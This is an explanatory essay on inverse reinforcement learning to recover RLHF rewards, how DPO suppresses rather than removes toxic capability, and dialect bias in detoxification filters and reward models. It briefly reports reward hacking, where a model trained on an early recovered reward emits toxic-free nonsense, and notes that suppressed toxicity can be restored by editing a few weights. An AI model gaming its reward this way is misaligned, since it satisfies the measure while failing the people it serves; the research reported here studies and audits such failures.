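The 70M results are good evidence that a recovered reward can work as a training signal. RLHF roughly halved toxicity, and so did retraining on the recovered reward. Toxicity was slightly lower with the recovered reward, but the difference is well within the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the recovered reward was better than the original.

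The 410M results are much weaker evidence. Retraining matched RLHF almost exactly, but RLHF had lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so there was hardly any effect to reproduce. RLHF may have had so little effect because the researchers trained this larger model with a lower learning rate and a nearly three times stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point.

In the failed RLHF run, the model's outputs were about as toxic after training as before, so the "before" and "after" examples contained almost no information about the reward. For the 70M model, the reward inferred from them classified every test comment as non-toxic, and training on it made the model more toxic than it had been after SFT.

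### Many rewards fit the same examples

Suppose every toxic comment in a training set contains a swearword and no other comment does. A reward that penalises hostility and a reward that penalises swearing will both fit the data perfectly, but only the first will penalise a politely worded threat. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability because the examples don't identify a single reward.

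The group fitted the 70M reward over 60 rounds and kept the version from each. Eight versions classified comments about equally well, but some gave toxic comments large penalties while others gave non-toxic comments large bonuses. The rewards also differed on individual sentences. One test comment tells somebody to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ends with an insult. Deleting the insult raised the known reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The 410M reward rose from −8.74 to −2.27, so it still gave an ordinary request a negative score. The 70M reward hardly changed (1.37 to 1.39).

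The group sees this variety as a strength because people have different views about toxicity, and a practitioner can pick the reward that suits the task or combine several. But a practitioner who picks a reward for its suitability is choosing it rather than discovering it. The 60 versions are also snapshots of one fitting process on one set of labels, and nothing in the experiment links the differences between them to differences between people.

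Members of the group have since tried to narrow the range of possible rewards. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric account of the problem. Each pair of examples rules out every set of weights that would rank the pair in the wrong order:

$$\theta^\top\big(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $o^+$ is the better output and $o^-$ the worse one. The weights that satisfy all of these conditions form a cone, and the cone is often wide. Patel and colleagues' method pays extra attention to pairs that the reward gets wrong or nearly wrong, and demands a larger margin on them. They prove that this shrinks the set of possible weights.

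The proof is less helpful than it sounds because multiplying all the weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing the ranking of any two outputs. Unless something else limits the size of the weights, the new conditions rule out almost no rankings. Patel and colleagues do penalise large weights in part of their model, so the method may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

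The results are mixed. The experiment compared the recovered rewards with the true one, which had trained the model, using a distance that ignores scale and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for exact opposites. The standard version of one IRL method had a distance of 0.71. Adding the extra attention to failures reduced it to 0.63 when outside toxicity labels identified the failures, but increased it to 0.82 when the method had to find them by itself. That last version was still the best at classifying outputs, so a reward can evidently become a better classifier while moving further from the true reward.

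*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) measures the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over possible weights, which it updates in five rounds as more pairs arrive. Training a model on the average reward after the first round led to reward hacking. Given a profane prompt, the model wrote fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and lowered toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

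This method can show that the plausible rewards have converged, but not that they have converged on the right one. If a property depends on information that the features leave out, more examples will narrow the estimate without correcting it.

### The strongest version of the claim

The original group justifies choosing toxicity by describing it as one of the most fundamental goals of RLHF and a main safety benchmark in industry and academia. These reasons concern how often people use toxicity, which is in large part because Perspective is available. They don't show that toxicity is typical of other signals in any way that matters to the method.

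The claim can still be read sensibly, because none of the four steps is specific to toxicity. In the toy experiment, the researchers could have replaced the two lists of adjectives with lists of outdated and current job titles and run the same code. Like the DPO loss, the margin loss works on any pair of examples in which one is better than the other.

The group also states that a practitioner needs examples from the trained model and features rich enough to separate desirable from undesirable behaviour. For a closed model whose training signal is unknown, they advise choosing test prompts that capture the property of interest, such as factuality.

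On this reading, the claim is that the method works for any property the features can separate. This is close to true by definition, since the linear layer only has to find the separation. Nearly all of the difficulty is in whether the features can separate a given property. The researchers showed that they do so well enough for rude comments, and didn't test any other property.

### An answer without its question

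The reward $R(o)$ gives each output one score, whatever the prompt was. But "Sydney" should score higher than "Canberra" as an answer to which Australian city is the largest, and lower as an answer to which is the capital. No output-only reward can satisfy both requirements. If the two questions are equally common in the training data, the margin loss is lowest when both answers have the same score, so the recovered reward would contain no information about either fact.

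Adding the question fixes this example and is easy to do, since the usual RLHF reward $r(x,y)$ already takes a prompt as well as a response. The restriction therefore comes from the experiment, not RLHF. Answers in full sentences would also help, since "Sydney is the capital of Australia" contains enough of the question to be false by itself.

A factuality reward needs a source of information about whether a claim is false. Here the features come from a frozen language model, and a larger model might represent the relevant fact well enough for a linear layer to find it. But a reward built this way measures whether a claim fits what the feature model learned in pretraining, including any popular misconceptions. It can't check a claim about last week's news or a confidential document. "Profits rose by 4%" might be an accurate summary of one company's report and a false summary of another's.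 A factuality reward therefore needs the form $R(x, o, e)$, where $x$ is the question, $o$ is the output and $e$ is the evidence.

Toxicity sometimes depends on the prompt too. "I completely agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather and hateful after a call for ethnic cleansing. But insults and threats are usually recognizable without the prompt, so a reward based only on the output catches many of them.

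Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested what happens when a reward ignores the question. They built rewards by hand from simple features, trained a model on each, and checked its progress with a strong open reward model that they treated as the gold standard. Their simplest reward was the length of the response. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell, while the length reward kept rising. Adding a penalty for repetition, which also depends only on the response, made the fall smaller but didn't prevent it.

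The gold score rose reliably once Kim and Seo added a measure of the response's relevance to the question. For questions with a constrained answer, such as how many films are in a series, their final version also dropped the length bonus and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. In this experiment, the reward had to take the question into account, but rewarding relevance alone failed.

The experiment doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, because its gold standard was a model of preferences. Similarity to a reference answer is also a rough test of truth. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, a program that compares texts by topic may well score "Sydney" nearly as high as "Canberra", since both are Australian cities.

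### A bias that no single output contains

Demographic association is harder to judge. Even the question and a perfect encyclopedia may not be enough to detect bias in a single output, because the bias may appear only across many outputs, as with the nurse stories earlier.

Suppose a developer starts with a model that makes the nurse a woman in 95 stories out of 100 and wants an even split. An output-only reward has to give one score to a story with "she" and another to the same story with "he". Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training would move the model entirely to the higher-scoring pronoun. With the penalty, the formula for the best policy gives

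$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{she})}{\pi^*(\text{he})} = \frac{0.95}{0.05}\; e^{\,(r_{\text{she}} - r_{\text{he}})/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The two pronouns become equally likely if "he" scores $\beta \ln 19$, or about $2.9\beta$, more than "she".

So an output-only reward can produce an even split, but only if the developer calculates the scores for this model and this $\beta$. With the same scores, a model that starts at 70% women would end at about 11%, because the scores correct one model's split rather than measure the quality of a story.

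An auditor who compares stories from before and after this training would find that, among pairs with different pronouns, the later story has "he" 19 times out of 20. IRL would recover the reward the developer used, which strongly favours male nurses, but an auditor reading it would probably conclude that the developer wanted a bias towards men.

A better signal would score many outputs together, as in $R(o_1, \dots, o_n)$, or compare matched pairs. For example, a developer could request two reference letters using prompts that differ only in the employee's name, and penalise any difference in how competent the two employees sound, even though each letter might be fair when read alone.

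A reward based only on the output could penalise some biased outputs, such as "Women can't do mathematics". But in the test that Li and colleagues use, a model says whether it agrees with stereotyped statements. The biased output is then just "yes", so the reward has to be based on the prompt as well.

### What a developer would have to replace

The researchers could use Jigsaw's comments as they were because each comment makes sense by itself, but testing factuality or association would first require different data. For factuality, a developer would need true and false answers to the same questions, along with evidence. The answers should be similar in length and tone, or the recovered reward might favour long or cautious answers instead of accurate ones. For association, the developer would need many outputs from each prompt, or matched versions of the prompts.

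Labeling text for factual accuracy or bias would take more work than labeling it for toxicity. A person can usually label a comment as toxic by reading it. A fact-checker has to look things up, and a long answer may contain ten true claims and one false one, so the developer also needs a rule for combining the verdicts into a single label. For biased associations, there may be no label for an individual text, only one for a set of texts compared with a chosen reference.

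The features would need new inputs too. For factuality, the group suggests named-entity consistency, which requires two texts because it checks the names in an output against those in a source. Small feature models would also be a greater handicap, because a model with 70 million parameters can probably represent swearing quite well but is unlikely to know many facts.

A linear layer could still compute the final reward. For factuality, the features would describe the question, the answer and the evidence together, and training could otherwise proceed as before. When a score covers a whole set of outputs, PPO can't determine from it which ones to make more likely. The developer would have to divide the score among the outputs, for instance by calculating how much each one moved the total away from the reference.

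Finally, the test prompts have to give the model a chance to fail. RealToxicityPrompts does this for toxicity, but it would reveal little about whether the model knows Australia's capital. A factuality test needs questions with known answers, and an association test needs prompts that leave the person's group unspecified or vary it systematically. The failed RLHF run is a warning here too. If training changed only a few rare facts or shifted a pronoun's frequency from 55% to 50%, the outputs on a general set of prompts might differ too little to learn from.

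The claim holds only for optimisation. Given suitable pairs and features, the same loss can fit a reward for any of the three signals, and a developer can train a model on that reward. But the experiment's reward is a function of one output, and its data and tests suit that choice. Factuality usually needs a reward that takes more inputs, and association often needs one that takes many outputs. "Without loss of generality" is therefore wrong for the experiment as the group set it up, though a more general version of the method could handle both signals.

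### Later work on other signals

Bou and colleagues tested reward recovery on helpfulness as well as toxicity. For helpfulness, they used Anthropic's preference data, treated an existing helpfulness reward model as the true reward, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The recovered reward still depended only on the output.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the recovered helpfulness reward ranked 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 77% for toxicity. The gap was much larger when the rewards scored single texts, with an AUC of 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.92 for toxicity, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the toxicity AUC was only 0.83, but the helpfulness AUC was the same.

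This is roughly what we would expect if the missing prompt were the problem. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a reward can often rank them by general quality without the prompt. That doesn't work for a single response, because a good recipe is useless to someone who asked for directions. Bou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and others are possible. For example, helpfulness is vaguer than toxicity and has no obvious cut-off. Repeating the experiment with the prompt included in the features would be a simple test.

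*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses IRL to learn a reward for reasoning from expert examples, for tasks where developers find it hard to define one themselves. It uses the reward to train a model, whereas the Imperial group wanted to discover what a trained model had already learned. *IR³* (2026) is closer to that aim, since it reconstructs a model's implicit objective and then searches the recovered reward for features linked to reward hacking. It notes that researchers have rarely used IRL to audit models after RLHF.

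The Imperial group is also more cautious about changing the signal in its later papers. Bou and colleagues list factuality and bias as future extensions, and Patel and colleagues leave factual errors and faithfulness to source material for future work with larger models.

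## What training against toxicity changes, and whose language it affects

Training against toxicity usually lowers a model's toxicity score, but the score doesn't measure what changed inside the model or how well the model still handles harmless text. Experiments suggest that the training suppresses toxic language more than it removes it, and that it damages the model's handling of ordinary English more for some speakers than for others.

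### Directions that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model with 24 layers. For each token it reads, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Much of the adding is done by neurons, of which each layer has 4,096. A neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the current list $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds in proportion to that response:

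$$x \;\to\; x + \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x).$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers roughly unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero. Every word in the vocabulary also has a vector, and a neuron makes a word more likely if the neuron's value vector points in the same direction as the word's vector.

The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to find the neurons that matter for toxicity. They used about 560,000 comments with Jigsaw's toxicity labels, and the probe classified 94% of the held-back comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One of these promotes words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

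To test whether these directions cause toxic text or only accompany it, Lee and colleagues subtracted them from the last layer while the model was writing. On 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted a single value vector, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's direction.

Next they trained the model with DPO. To make the preference pairs, they prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and used its ordinary continuation as the preferred response. For the rejected response, they used the probe to push the model towards toxic words during generation. This produced 24,576 pairs without anyone comparing two responses, and training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs.

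DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic value vectors were still in place, but their neurons responded less because tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers had together shifted $x$ away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. If $k_i \cdot x$ drops from 2 to −0.1, a neuron adds almost nothing to the list, even though its key and value have not changed.

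Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses rather than removes the ability to write toxic text. When they changed a handful of weights in the trained model, its toxicity returned to the original level. They suspect that DPO makes many tiny changes instead of a few large ones because it penalizes drifting from the starting model, and tiny changes disturb the model's other behaviour less. They didn't test this by training without the penalty.

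### A correction from larger models

Later work found that quieter toxic neurons explain only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They set the responses of each original model's toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels and changed nothing else. If quieter toxic neurons were the whole explanation, this should have lowered toxicity as much as DPO did. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

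The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across the whole network. Just over half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction during DPO, and the others moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two.

The correction concerns where the change happens and leaves the conclusion about bypassing intact. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked", but they infer this from how small and scattered the shifts are, whereas Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back, though only in one small model. Yang and colleagues expect a similar pattern when DPO trains on biased and unbiased text or on facts and misinformation, but they haven't tested this. Treating toxicity as a single direction may also be a simplification.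 When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

Findings about DPO may not apply to models trained with PPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six alignment algorithms across three model architectures. DPO often distorted the model's internal representation of preferences and made preferred and rejected text harder to tell apart, while PPO largely preserved the original structure.

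In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the toxic representations themselves. They attached a small classifier that predicts, token by token, whether the model's internal representations come from a toxic or a non-toxic continuation, and trained the model to make those predictions wrong. A penalty kept the model's own predictions on the non-toxic continuations close to the original ones. With GPT-2 small, this method had a toxicity score of 0.096 on prompts like those in training, compared with 0.151 for DPO, and toxicity was also harder to restore afterwards. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters.

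### When harmless text becomes harder to predict

Lee and colleagues also checked whether DPO had damaged the model's general ability. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. DPO raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 21.7 to 23.3, a small increase. But Wikipedia articles use one formal kind of English, so the test doesn't measure whether the model got much worse at other kinds.

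In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 medium, all of which relied on comments with Jigsaw's toxicity labels.

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains the model further on non-toxic comments.
- Plug and play language models (PPLM) use a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers as it writes.
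- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model that has learned from non-toxic text.
- Filtering generates ten outputs and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

The researchers tested the results on tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English (English typical of white Americans). They also collected 1,000 tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

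Detoxification made toxic tweets less predictable to the model, as intended, but it also made harmless tweets less predictable, by unequal amounts. Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. The clearest figures for African American English come from GeDi, whose strength the researchers could adjust. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400. No developer would knowingly release a model so useless for the dialect, but the gap also widened with strength for the other techniques.

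Some of the increase probably has nothing to do with toxicity, because the methods were trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets. That difference affects tweets in both dialects, so it explains the overall rise better than the gap between them. The test may even understate the problem, because it used Perspective to select harmless tweets. The sets therefore probably omit many harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic, and a detoxified model would be especially likely to handle those badly.

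Perplexity is a poor measure of what a user would notice, so Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models and the original. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but crowdworkers rated their continuations lower for prompts in African American English than for prompts in White-aligned English, especially on whether they stayed on topic. One prompt described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the African American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The crowdworkers saw only 50 prompts in each dialect, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

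### Filtering the training text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern at DeepMind with a model about four times as large. They trained it from scratch on web text after deleting every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The lowest cut-off left only 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM and a filter on the model's outputs. They trained a separate classifier for the filter, because using Perspective to both filter and evaluate the outputs would have been circular.

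The methods worked well by the usual measure. With 25 continuations per prompt, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 1% under the strongest combinations of methods. But the strictest training filter made the model predict web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Before filtering, the loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets (perplexities of about 250 and 120). African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the training text, which probably accounts for much of that gap. Filtering raised the loss on both dialects, but more on African American English.

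Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been easier to predict than those about European Americans, yet their loss increased more than any other ethnic group's. The model's earlier weaknesses therefore don't fully explain which groups filtering affected most.

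A small rise in loss isn't proof that a method is harmless. Suppose an output filter lets a flagged text through with probability $\varepsilon$. The filtered model then gives any text at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability, so the loss per token rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

for a text of $n$ tokens. A filter could block all but one in 100 million texts about actresses, and the loss on a 100-token text would still rise by no more than 0.18. Users would practically never see such a text.

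Human raters agreed with Perspective that detoxification had reduced toxicity overall. But after the strongest detoxification, they judged that most of the outputs Perspective still scored above 0.75 were not toxic. As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts a classifier flags. If a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones, cutting the toxic share of outputs from 10% to 0.1% raises false alarms from about 9% of flagged texts to about 92%.

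Perspective wrongly gave high toxicity scores to a description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons that mentions "spiccato", a bowing technique (0.95). The classifier probably picked up the first letters of both words, which spell an ethnic slur. It also made errors on text about gay people. Among outputs scoring above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4% for the unfiltered model to 30% for the most strictly filtered one. One of the researchers read 50 of the outputs containing the word and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

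When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective found toxic continuations for 72% of prompts in African American English and 59% of White-aligned prompts. The strictest training filter reduced these figures to 22% and 14%. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects, before or after filtering. They rated only 100 continuations per condition, but the result suggests that much of the gap in Perspective's scores came from Perspective itself.

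### From biased labels to a weaker model

One cause is that annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language, according to research by Sap and others that Xu and colleagues cite. Another is the choice of comments. A lot of abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity.

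Welbl and colleagues scored 10,000 tweets in each dialect for toxicity, and 27.9% of those in African American English and 15.4% of the White-aligned ones scored above 0.5. A filter at 0.5 would remove these shares, but we need some assumptions to estimate how many of the removed tweets were harmless. Suppose that 10% of the tweets in each dialect are really toxic and that the filter catches 80% of those.

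| Per 10,000 tweets | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter | 2,790 | 1,540 |
| Toxic tweets removed | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless tweets removed | 1,990 | 740 |
| Share of the 9,000 harmless tweets lost | 22% | 8% |

Under these assumptions, the filter removes the same amount of toxic text from both dialects but nearly three times as much harmless text from African American English. This result depends on the assumption that toxicity is equally common in both dialects. For the false-positive rate to be 8% in both, about 27% of the African American English tweets would have to be toxic. The evidence about annotators and the human ratings of model outputs both make that unlikely, though neither directly measures how many of the tweets are toxic.

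A model trained on the filtered data sees less of an already rare dialect, so it predicts that dialect less well. The same classifier can also suppress the dialect when it is used as a reward instead of a filter. Suppose a developer uses $r = 1 - t$ as the reward, where $t$ is the toxicity score, and a harmless reply scores 0.36 in African American English and 0.26 in White-aligned English, the averages Welbl and colleagues found for the two sets of tweets. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the White-aligned version by $e^{0.10/0.05}$, or about 7.4. The policy therefore learns to avoid the dialect, even though the developer only meant to reduce toxicity.

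The internal methods may have the same weakness, because Lee and colleagues' probe was also trained on Jigsaw's labels. When Lee and colleagues split their toxic vectors into components, one of the main ones promoted "girlfriend" along with words for sex and women's bodies. They attribute this to the dataset and the language model. Subtracting such a component would presumably also make harmless sentences about girlfriends less likely.

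### Reward models and guard classifiers

GPT-2 and DeepMind's 1.4-billion-parameter model are now old, and developers have largely moved from toxicity classifiers to reward models that learn from human preferences. These reward models can also have a dialect bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models, all built on language models from 2023 and 2024. They used a program to translate 1,843 prompts, along with a preferred and a rejected response to each, into African American English. The program's rules change grammar and spelling, for example by dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"

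Every reward model picked the preferred response less often after translation into African American English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In the example about the PIN, one reward model favoured a refusal in the original version but a reply that revealed the number in the translated one. When someone asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model favoured sympathetic advice in the original version but a flat refusal after translation.

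All 17 reward models also scored responses lower after they were translated into African American English, by 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations. This held even when the prompt was in African American English, so training on these rewards would encourage a model to answer speakers of the dialect in White-aligned English.

The size of that preference is uncertain because the translations are artificial. Student linguists who speak the dialect rated similar translations highly for preserving meaning, but only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model might give a lower score to any text that reads oddly. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored the White-aligned version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear preference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which is also an unusual input for a reward model. The drop in accuracy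 is therefore better evidence of a problem than the raw scores are, although it too depends on the translations.

Recent evidence on guard classifiers such as Llama Guard, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, concerns slurs more than grammar. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests how moderation tools handle slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two of the three slurs tested at high rates, and it assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses largely to the same category, hate.

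Guard classifiers raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models acting as moderators, according to *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of moderation tools. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Moderators can miss harmful statements that don't contain a slur. For example, one general-purpose model passed a sentence saying that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

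Developers who train against different guard classifiers could also end up discouraging quite different text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measures agreement between guard classifiers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but only 0.34 and 0.30 with Llama Guard. Llama Guard differs partly because its categories come from Meta's usage policy, which gives heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property.

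### Remedies

Most proposed remedies address the labels. Xu and colleagues suggest changing how annotators work, and Sap and others had already introduced instructions asking annotators to consider a writer's likely dialect and race. But better labels cost more. Researchers have also developed ways to train a fair classifier on biased labels, but in 2021 Xu and colleagues considered even the best of these far from perfect. Neither they nor Welbl and colleagues tested whether a fairer classifier produces a detoxified model that handles dialects better.

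The best-supported remedy is to detoxify less aggressively, since the gap between dialects grew with the strength of the method. Welbl and colleagues' results show how much more toxic text this would allow. When they combined a training filter with an output filter, the strictest training cut-off (0.05) led to toxic text for 1% of non-toxic prompts and 8% of toxic ones. The mildest (0.2) led to toxic text for 2% and 16%, but kept 85% of the documents instead of 22%. For many uses that seems a good trade-off. But the output filter can still suppress harmless text about a group, and because of the bound on loss, a developer would have to read samples to find out whether it does.

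Reward models might improve if developers collected more preferences from speakers of African American English, whose dialect is rare in the existing data. Mire and colleagues recommend involving these speakers but didn't measure the effect, and they warn that more data would not remove the racial associations that can survive alignment. It's also unclear what the reward should favour. In one study they cite, speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some of these users may therefore want developers to penalise the dialect in replies, but none of them benefit when a reward model misjudges a reply because of it.

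## Demographic association as a training target

Detoxification can unintentionally change how well a model handles a group's language. A developer can instead train against demographic bias directly, but must then define unbiased behaviour. One definition sets the share of outputs that should concern each group. Another requires equal treatment of two people who differ only in their group. Researchers have trained models using both definitions, and the results depend heavily on how they measure bias afterwards.

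### Constraints on one text and on many

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to write biographies of women more often. They distinguish pointwise constraints, which apply to each text, such as "every biography must be about an athlete", from distributional constraints. A distributional constraint, such as "half of the biographies must be about women", applies to everything the model might write, so no single biography can satisfy or break it.

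Both kinds fit one formula. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if text $x$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint sets the average of $\phi$ over the texts that the target model $p$ would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\phi(x)\big] = \bar\mu.$$

The constraint is pointwise when $\bar\mu = 1$, because the average can only reach 1 if every text has the property, and distributional when $\bar\mu = 0.5$.

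Many models could satisfy such a constraint, including a useless one that alternates between two memorised biographies, one of a woman and one of a man. Khalifa and colleagues therefore choose the distribution that satisfies the constraint and stays as close as possible to the original model $a$, as measured by the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)$. That distribution has a known form:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, a(x)\, e^{\lambda \phi(x)}.$$

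This has the same form as the best policy under RLHF, with $\lambda$ in place of $r/\beta$. The developer chooses the share and calculates $\lambda$ from it, whereas in RLHF the share results from the reward the developer chooses.

The original model wrote about women in 7.4% of its biographies. An even split requires multiplying the odds that a biography is about a woman by $0.926/0.074$, or about 12.5, which makes $\lambda$ about 2.5. Each biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as probable as before, and every other biography about half as probable.

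Since all biographies of women get the same boost, their probabilities relative to one another don't change. If nine in ten of the women in the original model's biographies were actresses, nine in ten would still be actresses in the target. The constraint corrects how often women appear but doesn't change the association between women and particular jobs. A developer who cares about that association needs further constraints, such as requiring that half of the scientists be women.

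### Training towards the target

The formula can compare the probabilities of two texts but can't generate text. Khalifa and colleagues turn it into a working model as follows.

1. They generate 20,000 texts with the original model and weight each by $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$. They then adjust $\lambda$ until the weighted share of women is close to the target.
2. They make two copies of the original model. One is the policy $\pi_\theta$ that they will train, and the other, $q$, supplies texts for it to learn from.
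3. They sample texts from $q$ and update the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x).$$

4. They check from time to time whether $\pi_\theta$ has become a better match for the target than $q$. If it has, it replaces $q$, and sampling continues from the better model.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient points in the direction that makes the text more probable. At the start $q$ equals $a$, so the fraction is $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, and the policy learns from each biography of a woman as if it appeared 12.5 times in the sample. If $q$ matched the target exactly, every text would have the same weight and the push towards biographies of women would stop. A plain reward for writing about women has no such stopping point unless a drift penalty is added.

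### What happened to the biographies

The original model was GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), further trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. A simple rule identified biographies of women by their share of female pronouns. The table shows three of the six experiments.

| Experiment | Property | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
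| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Science, half of them women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share moved in the right direction or stayed near its target, but the large increases fell well short of their targets. This may be partly because Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting $\lambda$ once the squared error was below 0.01, which for a single share allows an error of up to ten percentage points. The effective target in the first experiment may therefore have been little more than 40% women, in which case 36.7% is quite close.

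That can't explain the result for science, which ended almost 20 points below its target. Rare properties seem to be hard to teach without damaging the model. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-2 write a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and trained GPT-2 on most of those. At the point in training when the model was best at predicting texts it hadn't seen, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. Training for longer raised the percentage, but by then the model had begun to memorise its examples.

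Khalifa and colleagues' detailed measurements of quality come from 17 experiments with pointwise constraints, so the effect on the quality of the biographies is less certain. In those experiments, their method stayed closer to the original GPT-2 than the alternatives and produced more varied texts. PPO with a drift penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often, but its texts sometimes lost nearly all variety. When the goal was very positive text, 4,418 of its 10,000 outputs were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

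The published sample biographies read much like ordinary GPT-2 text, including its mistakes. One introduces "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then refers to this person as "he", so the pronoun-based rule would presumably not count it as being about a woman.

### Which share is correct

Khalifa and colleagues aimed for 50% women, but they also cite a finding that 18.58% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women. Whether the training helped depends on which figure is the standard. Training cut the error from 43 percentage points to 13 relative to an even split, but raised it from 11 points to 18 relative to Wikipedia, because the original model wrote about women less often than Wikipedia does and the trained one wrote about them more often.

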